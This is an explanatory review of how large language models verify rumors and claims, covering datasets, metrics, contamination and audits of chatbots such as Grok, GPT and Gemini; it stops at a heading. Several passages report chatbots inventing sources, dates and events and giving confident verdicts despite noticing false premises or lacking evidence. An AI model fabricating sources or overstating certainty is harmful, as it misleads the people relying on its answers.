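# Using large language models to verify rumors and factual claims: what works, and how long or structured context causes errors

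## Rumors, reply threads and the verification task

A rumor is a claim that circulates before anyone has established whether it is true. It may later prove true or false, or never be settled. On social media, a rumor usually starts as a post, and other users reply with doubts, support, links to news reports or jokes. Journalists and fact-checkers sift this material by hand, which is slow, and since the early 2010s computer scientists have tried to automate parts of the job. The newest tool is the large language model, a system that is trained on huge amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary prose. Anyone can give it a claim, with or without the replies, search results or other evidence, and ask whether the claim is true.

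In their survey of the field, *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017) define a rumor as something unverified at the time of posting. They complain that some researchers use the word only for false information. Ma, Gao and Wong (2017) use both senses in *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning*. They gloss rumors as "fake information" in the abstract, then sort them into true, false and unverified ones. In what follows, a claim is any statement that could be true or false, and a veracity label is the verdict someone assigns to it. One possible verdict is "unverified", which means that the available evidence does not settle whether the claim is true.

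### Three tasks, often under one name

Suppose a post at nine in the morning reads "The Harbor Bridge is closed." Rumor detection, in the strict sense, means determining whether this information was unconfirmed at nine o'clock. If it was, the post is a rumor, even if the bridge really had closed. Veracity classification means determining whether the bridge had closed. Claim verification against supplied evidence is the narrower task of determining whether particular sources, such as three news articles, support or contradict the claim. If the articles never mention the bridge, the right answer is "unverified", whether or not the bridge had closed.

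Papers often merge these tasks. Zubiaga and colleagues noted in their survey that some work labelled "rumor detection" was really judging truth, and papers on language models still use the label this way. *Can Large Language Models Detect Rumors on Social Media?* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as deciding whether a piece of news is fake or real. *Moderation Matters* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for assessing a claim's authenticity from its text and social context, meaning the replies, reposts and spreading pattern around it. Fact-checking researchers divide the work differently. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a review of 199 papers, separates finding claims worth checking, finding earlier fact-checks, retrieving evidence and verifying the claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based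 Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last of these, with the evidence fixed in advance. A score on one task is weak evidence of performance on another, so comparing results requires knowing which task each experiment tested.

### A thread as a tree and as flat text

A thread is a post together with all the replies under it. Each reply answers one particular message, so the thread forms a tree. Here is an invented one with six messages, numbered in order of posting:

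```
1  A cable on the Harbor Bridge has snapped. Bridge closed. [photo]
├── 2  That photo is from 2019.
│   └── 5  Wrong, look at the railings.
├── 3  Is this confirmed?
│   └── 4  Yes, police are turning cars back at the east ramp.
└── 6  Stay safe, everyone.
```

A language model takes in a single string of text, so someone has to flatten the tree first. The prompts that Liu and colleagues print put the comments in a row, each in quotation marks. In that style the model would receive roughly this:

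```
Claim: "A cable on the Harbor Bridge has snapped. Bridge closed."
Comments: "That photo is from 2019." "Is this confirmed?" "Yes, police
are turning cars back at the east ramp." "Wrong, look at the railings."
"Stay safe, everyone."
Is the claim true, false or unverified?
```

The flat version keeps the full text of the replies and the order of posting, but "Wrong, look at the railings" now comes right after the report about the police and looks like a denial of it. In the tree, it answers message 2, which doubts the photo, so it supports the claim. A reader who counts opinions in the flat version finds two denials and one confirmation, while the tree has two messages in favor and one against.

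Ma and colleagues write a thread as *T(r)* = ⟨*V*, *E*⟩, where *r* is the first post, *V* is the set of messages that respond to it and *E* is the set of links from each message to its direct responses. Each message is a triple (*u*, *c*, *t*) of the user who wrote it, its content, and the time elapsed since the first post. The flat list keeps the content of the comments and, if they are in chronological order, their order in time. It drops *E*, the actual delays and *u*. Without *u*, a model cannot tell five skeptics from one skeptic posting five times.

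Other ways of flattening lose other things. Zeng and colleagues mark depth with dashes, one for a reply to the claim, two for a reply to that reply:

```
-That photo is from 2019.
--Wrong, look at the railings.
-Is this confirmed?
--Yes, police are turning cars back at the east ramp.
-Stay safe, everyone.
```

This restores the links but loses the order of posting, since message 5 now comes before message 3. An older approach splits the tree into branches. In *All-in-one*, Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) take each path from the first post to a last reply, feed it to a model separately, and choose the label by a vote over the predictions for all the paths. The bridge thread has three branches (1-2-5, 1-3-4 and 1-6), and none contains both the doubt about the photo and the eyewitness report.

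When nearly all replies answer the first post directly, presenting the thread as a list loses little beyond names and times. A list loses more in longer arguments, so *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test built on complete discussions from sites such as Reddit and Hacker News, treats reading them as a problem of understanding reply trees.

### The test collections

Most rumor experiments with language models run on a few collections that predate those models.

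| Collection | Size | Average thread | Labels | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 and Twitter16 combined | 2,308 claims | 232 comments | non-rumor, true, false, unverified | debunking websites |
| Weibo | 4,174 claims | 816 comments | rumor, non-rumor | the platform's debunking service |
| PHEME | 6,425 threads, 2,402 of them rumors | 16 tweets | rumor or non-rumor; for rumors also true, false, unverified | journalists |
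| PHEMEPlus | 1,972 rumors from PHEME | PHEME threads plus news articles | true, false, unverified | journalists |

Ma and colleagues built the Twitter collections in their present form. They picked widely shared tweets about known events, gathered the retweets and replies, and took the verdict on each event from sites such as Snopes. They then adjusted the label to fit the individual tweet, so a post that denies a false rumor is labeled "true". The labels are three verdicts and "non-rumor", so a system has to detect rumors and classify their veracity in one step. The four labels are almost equally common.

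The average of 232 comments per source tweet includes plain reposts, which add no words. Dividing all the retweets and replies that Ma and colleagues collected by the number of source tweets gives exactly that figure. The Weibo threads also include plain reposts. One that Zeng and colleagues reproduce opens with more than twenty entries consisting only of the word "Forward".

The rumors in the dataset from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, are debunked posts published by the community management center of Sina, the company behind the platform. The non-rumors came from ordinary threads, as *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2018) describes. "Rumor" here therefore means "known to be false", and a "non-rumor" need not contain a factual claim. One example in Zeng and colleagues, correctly labelled "non-rumor", is a motivational text about changing one's perspective when tired.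 A model can classify such a post correctly without verifying anything, which matters for every score reported on this dataset. The sizes also vary between papers. *A Gradient Tree Boosting based Approach to Rumor Detecting on Sina Weibo* (2018) counts 4,664 events, with the same average of 816 comments and a range from 10 to 59,318.

The PHEME dataset comes closest to newsroom conditions. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, collected tweets as nine news stories unfolded in 2014 and 2015, including the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting and the Germanwings crash. Journalists who had followed the events identified the rumors and recorded how each one turned out. The task is hard for people too. One of the researchers behind *All-in-one*, who was not a journalist, labelled the rumor stories from the five largest events and agreed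 with the journalists' verdicts in only 60 to 65% of cases.

*PHEMEPlus* (Dougrez-Lewis, Kochkina and colleagues, 2022) adds outside evidence for those five events. It used each rumor as a Google query and restricted the results by date to exclude articles that later debunked the rumor. It also compared the results with the pages that users had linked in their replies. The search found 3,817 distinct pages and the replies linked to 601, but only about a hundred appeared in both. Replies and news coverage are thus largely separate sources, so a system that reads only one misses much of the evidence in the other.

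Researchers still use these collections. *An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media* (2025) draws on PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16, and Akhter and colleagues took their rumors from PHEME and their evidence from PHEMEPlus.

### Small trained models and zero-shot language models

Before language models could follow instructions, the standard way to verify rumors was to train a small model on threads with known labels. The most successful kind has been the graph neural network, which takes linked items, such as the messages in a reply tree, as input. It uses the reply links directly, so the thread doesn't have to be flattened into a sequence. The network first turns each message into a list of numbers, for instance by averaging number codes for its words. It then updates each list by mixing in the lists of linked messages. After two rounds, a reply's list includes information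 from messages two links away. Finally, the network combines all the lists into one and computes a probability for each label. Training adjusts the mixing weights until the predictions fit the labelled examples.

A small classifier needs labelled examples, and collecting verdicts on past rumors is laborious. Breaking news also brings names and vocabulary that no training set contains. Researchers who use PHEME test how well a model handles new events by training it on all events but one and scoring it on the one they held back. A small classifier also returns only a label and a probability, without evidence or reasoning that an editor could check.

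Zero-shot use of a language model avoids both problems in principle. The model needs only instructions and the claim, not labelled examples of the task, and it can give reasons. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about a story that Samsung had paid Apple a billion-dollar fine in coins, delivered by 30 trucks, the model labelled it fake and gave the impractical method of payment as a reason. A person can evaluate that reason, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its verdict, and Vykopal and colleagues list limited faithfulness to the evidence among the known weaknesses of these systems. Which kind of model scores higher on rumors varies between experiments.

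### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy, the share of items that a system labels correctly, misleads when most items have the same label. Of the 284 rumors in PHEMEPlus about the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, 10 are true, 8 are false and 266 are unverified. A program that labels every one of them "unverified" reaches an accuracy of 266/284, or 93.7%.

Macro-F1 exposes the trick. For each label, precision is the share of the system's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of the items truly bearing that label that the system finds. F1 combines the two:

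F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels, so a label with 8 items counts as much as one with 266. A program that labels every item "unverified" gets an F1 of 0.97 on that label and 0 on the other two, for a macro-F1 of 0.32.

A hypothetical second system finds 8 of the 10 true rumors and 6 of the 8 false ones, and labels the other four "unverified". It also mislabels 40 unverified rumors, 20 as true and 20 as false. Its accuracy falls to 84.5%, but its macro-F1 rises to 0.56, with F1 scores of 0.42 for true, 0.35 for false and 0.91 for unverified. Despite its lower accuracy, it is the only one of the two systems that would help someone looking for false rumors.

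The labels in the Twitter and Weibo collections are nearly balanced, so accuracy is a fair measure for each. But accuracy on one can't be compared directly with accuracy on the other, because random guessing scores about 25% with the four Twitter labels and about 50% with the two Weibo labels. Studies using the Twitter data also differ in which labels they include. Liu and colleagues kept only false rumors and non-rumors, while Zeng and colleagues used all four labels.

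*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared small trained models with zero-shot ones on a related task, classifying how Reddit users respond to misinformation. The best trained model reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 and the best zero-shot model 0.50. The gap was widest for replies that express belief in the false claim, where the trained model had an F1 of 0.52 and no zero-shot model with balanced performance exceeded 0.34. The zero-shot group included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two lighter commercial models, so the result doesn't show how stronger models would do.

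### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or their answers, in a model's training data. For rumors, the training data may include the published collection with its labels. More often, it probably includes the news stories and fact-checks that later established whether the rumors were true. In either case, a correct verdict may come from memorized answers, which are no help with a new rumor.

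Collections from before 2018 are highly vulnerable to contamination, because a model may already have learned in training how the rumors turned out. The PHEME events date from 2014 and 2015, and the Twitter labels come from public debunking sites that any broad collection of web text would include. According to its own output, GPT-3.5 had information up to January 2022, years after these rumors were settled. Later models have had even more opportunity to learn the outcomes. The date limit in PHEMEPlus does not solve this, since it restricts only the articles a model receives, not what the model learned in training.

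To try to measure the problem, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 each claim without any comments, asked whether it was true, and discarded every item for which the model could already supply the facts. This removed 18.8% of the Twitter items and 4.3% of the Weibo items, a difference they attribute to the scarcity of Chinese news in the training data. One discarded item reported that the former American football player Tyler Sash had a degenerative brain disease, and the model confirmed this and added detail.

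These percentages are better read as a minimum, because the filter treats a refusal to answer as a lack of knowledge, and whether a model refuses depends on how the question is worded. GPT-3.5 refused to judge the Samsung story when asked plainly, but gave a firm verdict when the prompt told it to consider writing style and common sense. That verdict may have been based only on plausibility, but a refusal cannot show that the story was absent from the model's training data. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their own results and give the Twitter data as an example.

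## Judging a claim without its thread

Suppose a language model receives the bridge rumor without the replies: "A cable on the Harbor Bridge has snapped. Bridge closed." It can use what it learned in training, how plausible the post sounds, and a web search if the system allows one.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can use without seeing a document. For the bridge, this may include its age, its design and earlier closures, but not this morning's events, because training ended months ago. For an old rumor, this knowledge may include the outcome, which is the contamination problem again.

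A model can assess a post's plausibility and writing style as soon as it appears, and a prompt can tell the model to weigh them, as Liu and colleagues' prompt did. These cues help with an outlandish claim, such as a billion-dollar fine paid in coins, but much less with an ordinary one, such as a bridge closure. Bridges do close, and a hoaxer can write a dry sentence as easily as an eyewitness can.

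Only a search can find evidence of whether the event happened, and only after someone has published it. An hour after the post, a search may find only copies of the rumor and an article about last year's repairs. The right answer is "unverified" until the police or a reporter confirms or denies the closure.

A model without information on an event can still score well above chance on a test about it. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned each day's BBC News reports into five-option questions for two weeks in February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. With search off, the models answered 51 to 61% of the North American questions correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. Many questions concerned new developments in stories the models already knew, so informed guesses were often right. With search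 on, the models scored 89 to 97%.

### Fifteen models on PolitiFact's claims

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, measured what each of these resources contributes to checking claims that professionals have already judged. They took the claims from PolitiFact, an American site that rates statements by politicians and viral posts on a six-step scale: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous). The claims date from 2007 to 2024, and the main comparison covers 6,137 of them.

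Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek received each claim with the name of the person or source behind it. They could choose one of the six labels or "not enough information". Some were standard models, others were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and some could search the web. In a separate condition, every model also received summaries of PolitiFact articles. The table gives macro-F1 for some of these models.

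| Model | Claim only | Claim plus six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o with search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

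On the claim alone, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Part of this is the scale. A model that answers "false" where PolitiFact chose "pants on fire" gets no credit, though it has understood the essential point. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy on PolitiFact claims with only two labels, true and false. Abstaining could only hurt, too, since every claim in the test had a verdict. Even so, the results are poor. GPT-4o's accuracy was 27%, and a program that answered "false" every time would have reached 31%, because that is PolitiFact's most common label. (Its macro-F1 would be only 0.08.)

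Reasoning added little. Where it helped, the average gain was 0.06, and one Gemini model did slightly worse with it. That makes sense if the models mostly lacked facts, since a model that doesn't know a senator's voting record can't learn it by thinking longer.

In tests by DeVerna and colleagues, search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but both Gemini models scored lower with it. They describe the overall benefit as moderate, which obscures this difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may hardly have used search. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer systems search far better, so the low scores are now mostly of historical interest and matter less than the conclusion drawn from the high ones.

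### Finding a verdict and reaching one

DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 condense each of more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles into a one-paragraph summary. For every claim, a search program then picked the three, six or nine summaries closest to it in wording and meaning. With these summaries, GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, and macro-F1 rose by 233% on average across all the models and settings. The researchers conclude that language models are limited by their access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it.

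The experiment can't support the part about reasoning. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in parentheses, and the collection included the article on the very claim under test. That article was among the top six results for 98% of claims and usually came first. A model could therefore score well by recognizing which of the six summaries concerned its claim and copying the verdict at the end, without weighing any evidence.

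A test of independent verification would withhold the fact-check and give the model the evidence the journalists had used, such as voting records, statistics and transcripts. Deleting the parentheses would not be enough, because GPT-3.5 was instructed to focus each summary on the article's main conclusion. DeVerna and colleagues report no such test.

Other results also fit the copying explanation. In the best configuration, GPT-4o with search and summaries, every "pants on fire" label the model gave was correct, but it gave that label to only 64% of the claims that should have had it. The search program was also much less likely to find the matching article for those claims. GPT-4o mini scored lower with the summaries when it could also search the web (0.81 against 0.89), perhaps because other pages competed with a verdict it already had.

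The method is still useful because false claims come back for years, and connecting a new post to an old fact-check saves time. But GPT-4o scored 0.90 on finding earlier fact-checks, which is a different task from verifying a claim.

The same doubt applies to web search whenever a fact-check is already online. GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat all rely heavily on fact-checking sites. *Althea* (2026) includes a small comparison on ten claims that fact-checkers had already ruled on. ChatGPT with GPT-5 reached the correct verdict on all ten, Google's AI Mode on nine and Perplexity on eight, while ordinary Google results were enough for eight.

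A new rumor has no fact-check to find, so the most relevant cases in the PolitiFact study are those where the search program missed the matching article. The models should have answered "not enough information" in these cases, but DeVerna and colleagues found that the models used this label unreliably. The models often gave a verdict without the relevant article and sometimes abstained when they had it. These errors barely affect the scores because the search program rarely missed an article. With breaking news, a missing article would be the normal case, but the study did not test breaking news.

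### Claims that nobody has checked yet

Since February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, have tested chatbots by asking them a neutrally worded question about each claim just before publishing their own article on it, and again afterwards. They used three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. In the first five months, the reporters recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after.

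Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. The count is also uneven, since one entry may cover several models. For example, three models accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane.

At least 27 of the 33 errors before publication concern the origin of a picture or video. Grok mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for one in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, and named an Israeli outlet as its source, along with a date and a street. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. If a model could not open the file, its mistake was answering at all, rather than misreading the image or video. Either way, these errors are weak evidence about how models judge claims in plain text, which account for only a handful of the errors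 on the list. In one of those, a Gemini model described a confrontation in the House of Commons that never happened.

Publishing a fact check helped the models, though not reliably. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture or a miscaptioned Green Party video corrected itself once Full Fact's article was online. But two Gemini models still treated a fake picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the website could find articles published since the original questions.

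Suzgun and colleagues report accuracy rates, which Full Fact does not, but for a different task. They gave six models with search 2,100 questions drawn from BBC services in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, 69.0%. These scores are high for news that was typically less than a day old, but they depend on the question format. On one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the models had to answer without a list of options.

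Most errors came from the search. In 39% of them the model had found nothing useful, and in another 33% it had found a related source with different details. For example, a Hindi report put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, but English sources gave 10 to 12%, and models based their answers on the English sources. Only 3% of errors came from misreading the right source. Accuracy on the Hindi questions was 79%, about ten points below the next-lowest language, and models answering those questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

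These questions are easier than rumors in one important way, because a reporter had already published the answer to each. Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in 100 English-language questions to see what happens when a question contains a mistake. One altered question attributed a figure on Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, to the Heritage Foundation, when a different organization had published it. The models could choose "insufficient information to answer", and accuracy on these questions is in effect how often they chose it.

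| Model | Correct on ordinary questions, all languages | Noticed the false detail | Correct on altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |

Claude noticed the false detail in 78 questions out of 100 but answered only 46 correctly, so it often noted the problem while reasoning but still picked a definite answer. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. With six options, 19% is close to guessing. The alterations were deliberately subtle, and 100 questions is a small sample, so these figures don't predict how often ordinary users will be misled. But they show that a high score on well-formed questions is a poor guide to how a model handles a question that contains a falsehood, as a question about a rumor may well do.

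Chatbots did considerably better against propaganda. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, to test six popular chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also left a story unchallenged less often than the first page of results from a search engine did.

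Chatbots caught most of these stories, while GPT-5 missed most of the altered details. This is probably because the stories had circulated widely enough for others to rebut them, whereas the altered details existed only in the test, so no page contradicted them directly. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits results that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, described to NPR, in which AI tools made more errors where dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

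All 15 stories in the NPR test were false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. A test's results also depend on how it counts refusals. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), another NewsGuard audit, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Declining to answer is a failure when a falsehood is well documented, but it may be the best response available in the first hour of a rumor.

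Chatbots can give old information even on quieter subjects. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated policies or figures as current.

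### Fact-checking bots on X

On X, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and Grok, the platform's chatbot, will answer publicly. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025.

The study compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) summarizes a newer version of the study, which used 188 posts and found a smaller gap, with 57.9% agreement for Grok 3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. Because the experts agreed with each other on only about six posts in ten, even an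 excellent bot could not agree with them much more often.

The earlier version also found that Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often when researchers queried it through the developer channel than when it replied on X. This is the reverse of Google's complaint about Full Fact, so tests through a developer channel may understate or overstate the quality of the answers the public gets.

Wack and Warren collected a 10% sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026, 47,899 in all, and used a Claude model to sort the answers. About 90% of the answered requests were about the facts in a post, and only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. Full Fact's list of errors consists mostly of images and videos, so it covers a small part of what people ask Grok.

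Grok rated 40.0% of 24,439 posts true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge the remaining 2.1%. We can't tell how many it should have declined without knowing what evidence existed at the time, but 2.1% is low for a bot that people use on breaking news. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no support, so most users couldn't check the verdict.

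As a check, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This suggests Grok wasn't simply approving or rejecting everything. But both systems search the same web, so they can make the same mistakes.

For most of these posts, Grok's answer was the only public check. X also runs Community Notes, in which users write corrections and rate each other's. A note appears under a post once enough raters find it helpful. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 84.4% had no note of any kind and 3.3% had a visible one. *Asking Grok* (2026) found little overlap between the posts that users bring to Grok and those with notes.

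The bots may also be drawing people away from writing notes. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that the numbers of contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below their projected trend in the three months after Grok's launch on X. The method compares actual activity with a forecast, so it can't rule out other causes. If the decline is real, it could eventually hurt the bots too, because they do best when a person has already checked the claim.

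Grok has struggled with breaking news since its early months on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts from June 2025 and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory verdicts on wartime claims. The study covered an older version of Grok, but Full Fact found the same kind of error in Grok 4 during the 2026 war with Iran.

### Disagreement between models

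The accuracy studies cover models up to about Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, plus whatever versions the public chatbots were running in July 2026. No published study of this kind appears to include the current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The closest is *Beyond Benchmarks* (version 1.1, August 2026), which compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, all with web search. Lenz, which released the study, sells fact-checking and so has a commercial interest in showing that a single chatbot is not enough.

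The study measures disagreement, not accuracy, because nobody established the correct answers. Lenz took 1,000 recent claims from its own users, reworded them in neutral language, and asked each model to rate each claim as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false. The models could not abstain. Claude Fable 5 failed to return a usable answer on 145 claims, so an older Claude model replaced it on those. With these replacements, 997 claims had five verdicts each.

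| Largest gap between any two verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, all five agree | 365 | 37% |
| One step, such as true and mostly true | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps | 75 | 8% |
| Four steps, true and false | 34 | 3% |

Lenz reports that the models fail to agree on 63% of claims. In most of these cases, their verdicts differ by only one step, which can reflect where a model draws the line between "true" and "mostly true". The 23% with a gap of two steps or more is a better measure of real dispute. On the 34 claims that one model called true and another called false, at least one model was almost certainly wrong, but the data can't show which. Unanimous agreement doesn't prove a verdict correct either, since all five models may have relied on the same mistaken article.

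The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 10, and 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10, so a high rating from one model is not very informative. Gemini gave itself a 10 on 69% of claims and Claude Fable 5 did so on 18%, although the two chose the same verdict 69% of the time. The five models' ratings are more useful together. There was a gap of two steps or more on only 3% of the 451 claims where every model gave at least a 9, compared with 54% of the 149 claims where at least one model gave a 6 or lower.

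## Judging a rumor from the replies

Replies to a post can contain evidence before any article does. An hour after the post about the Harbor Bridge, a web search may find nothing useful, but the thread already contains a report that police are turning cars back at the east ramp. Replies also contain guesses, jokes and lies, so a model that reads them has to work out which ones are relevant to the claim.

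*SemEval-2017 Task 8* (2017), a public competition on rumor verification, labels each reply as support, denial, query or comment. In the bridge thread, "That photo is from 2019" is a denial, "Is this confirmed?" is a query and "Stay safe, everyone" is a comment. These labels show a reply's stance but not the grounds for it. "Yes, police are turning cars back at the east ramp" and "Yes, it's true" both count as support, though only the first gives a detail that others can check and that the writer may have seen in person.

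Denials also help most when they point to something readers can check, such as the original of a recycled photo. A query suggests the post gave no convincing source. It isn't evidence that the bridge is open, but it may prompt a witness to answer, as it does in this thread.

Many replies don't help. Some are jokes, and a model that takes sarcasm literally may count "Well done!" as support. Ten people who repeat one mistaken news alert add no evidence beyond the alert itself. Coordinated accounts can also fake agreement. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Social Bot-Aware Graph Neural Network for Early Rumor Detection*, trained a bot detector on user profiles and found that bots were very active early in a rumor's spread. A prompt that contains only the text of the comments omits the details their detector used, such as account age and follower counts. However, replacing the bot scores with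 random numbers lowered their rumor classifier's accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.9 points.

### How well replies track the truth

For their PHEME study, Zubiaga and colleagues had crowd workers label 4,842 tweets in 330 rumor threads. The workers recorded each tweet's stance on the rumor, how certain it sounded and what evidence it gave. Stance was hard to judge. Individual workers agreed with the majority on 81% of the first posts but only 62% of the replies.

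Before anyone had settled a rumor, support outweighed denial whether the rumor was true or false. The median balance between the two was 0.156 for rumors that turned out true, 0.067 for those that turned out false, and 0.043 for those never settled. (Some of the paper's reported medians are negative, which its formula can't produce. They make sense if zero means equal support and denial.) Denials outnumbered support only for false rumors that someone had already debunked. A program that judged rumors by counting support and denial would therefore label most new rumors true.

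Other signals were no better at separating true rumors from false ones. Before the debunking, 89% of the tweets that took a side in the median false rumor offered some kind of evidence, compared with 85% for true rumors. The workers recorded whether a tweet had a link, picture, quotation or argument, but not how good the evidence was. Tweets about false rumors sounded about as certain as those about true ones. Accounts with many followers relative to the number they followed tended to support rumors whether or not they were true, and most of the accounts with the highest ratios belonged to news organizations.

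Chance also affects which replies a post gets. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes two Weibo users who posted the same false report of an actor's death in identical words. One post drew denials and the other drew support, so a model that relied on the replies could give them different verdicts.

### Why early silence means little

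In the PHEME data, the median true rumor took about two hours to resolve, and the median false one took over 14. A false rumor may therefore circulate for most of its first day without a decisive rebuttal.

A lack of rebuttals is weak evidence that a rumor is true after an hour, but it can be much stronger evidence after a day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rumor is as likely to be false as true. A false rumor has a 20% chance of drawing a solid rebuttal within an hour, and a true one has a 5% chance of drawing a mistaken rebuttal that looks solid. After an hour without either, the probability that the rumor is false has fallen only from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95), or 46%. If the chance of a rebuttal to a false rumor rises to 80% within a day, while the chance for a true one stays at 5%, a day without a rebuttal lowers the probability to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or 17%. So a system that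 treats a lack of rebuttals as evidence that a rumor is true needs to account for how old the thread is and how many people have seen it.

In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) measured how long Reddit threads go without anyone asking for or offering evidence. They searched the comments of 865 threads, posted in January and early February 2026 in two communities that discuss AI agents, for web addresses and words such as "source", "proof" and "verify". About 80% of threads in r/moltbook, where discussion is speculative, never had such a comment, compared with about 60% in the more technical r/openclaw.

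Popular threads were more likely to get such a comment, but it came later. In r/moltbook, 33% of the threads in the top quarter by score had at least one, against 16% of the rest. Where one appeared, the median wait was 4.21 hours in the popular threads and 0.34 hours in the others. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that people see a popular post and assume someone else has checked it.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the delay is how long threads stay active. The r/moltbook threads averaged only two comments each. A thread that ends after twenty minutes can only get its first request for evidence within those twenty minutes, while one that stays active all day can get it in the evening. The cutoff for a "popular" thread was also low, at a score of about five, and the keyword search counts any link, whether or not it supports anything. The study is better evidence that many threads contain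 no explicit checking than that popularity delays it.

### LeRuD's two prompts

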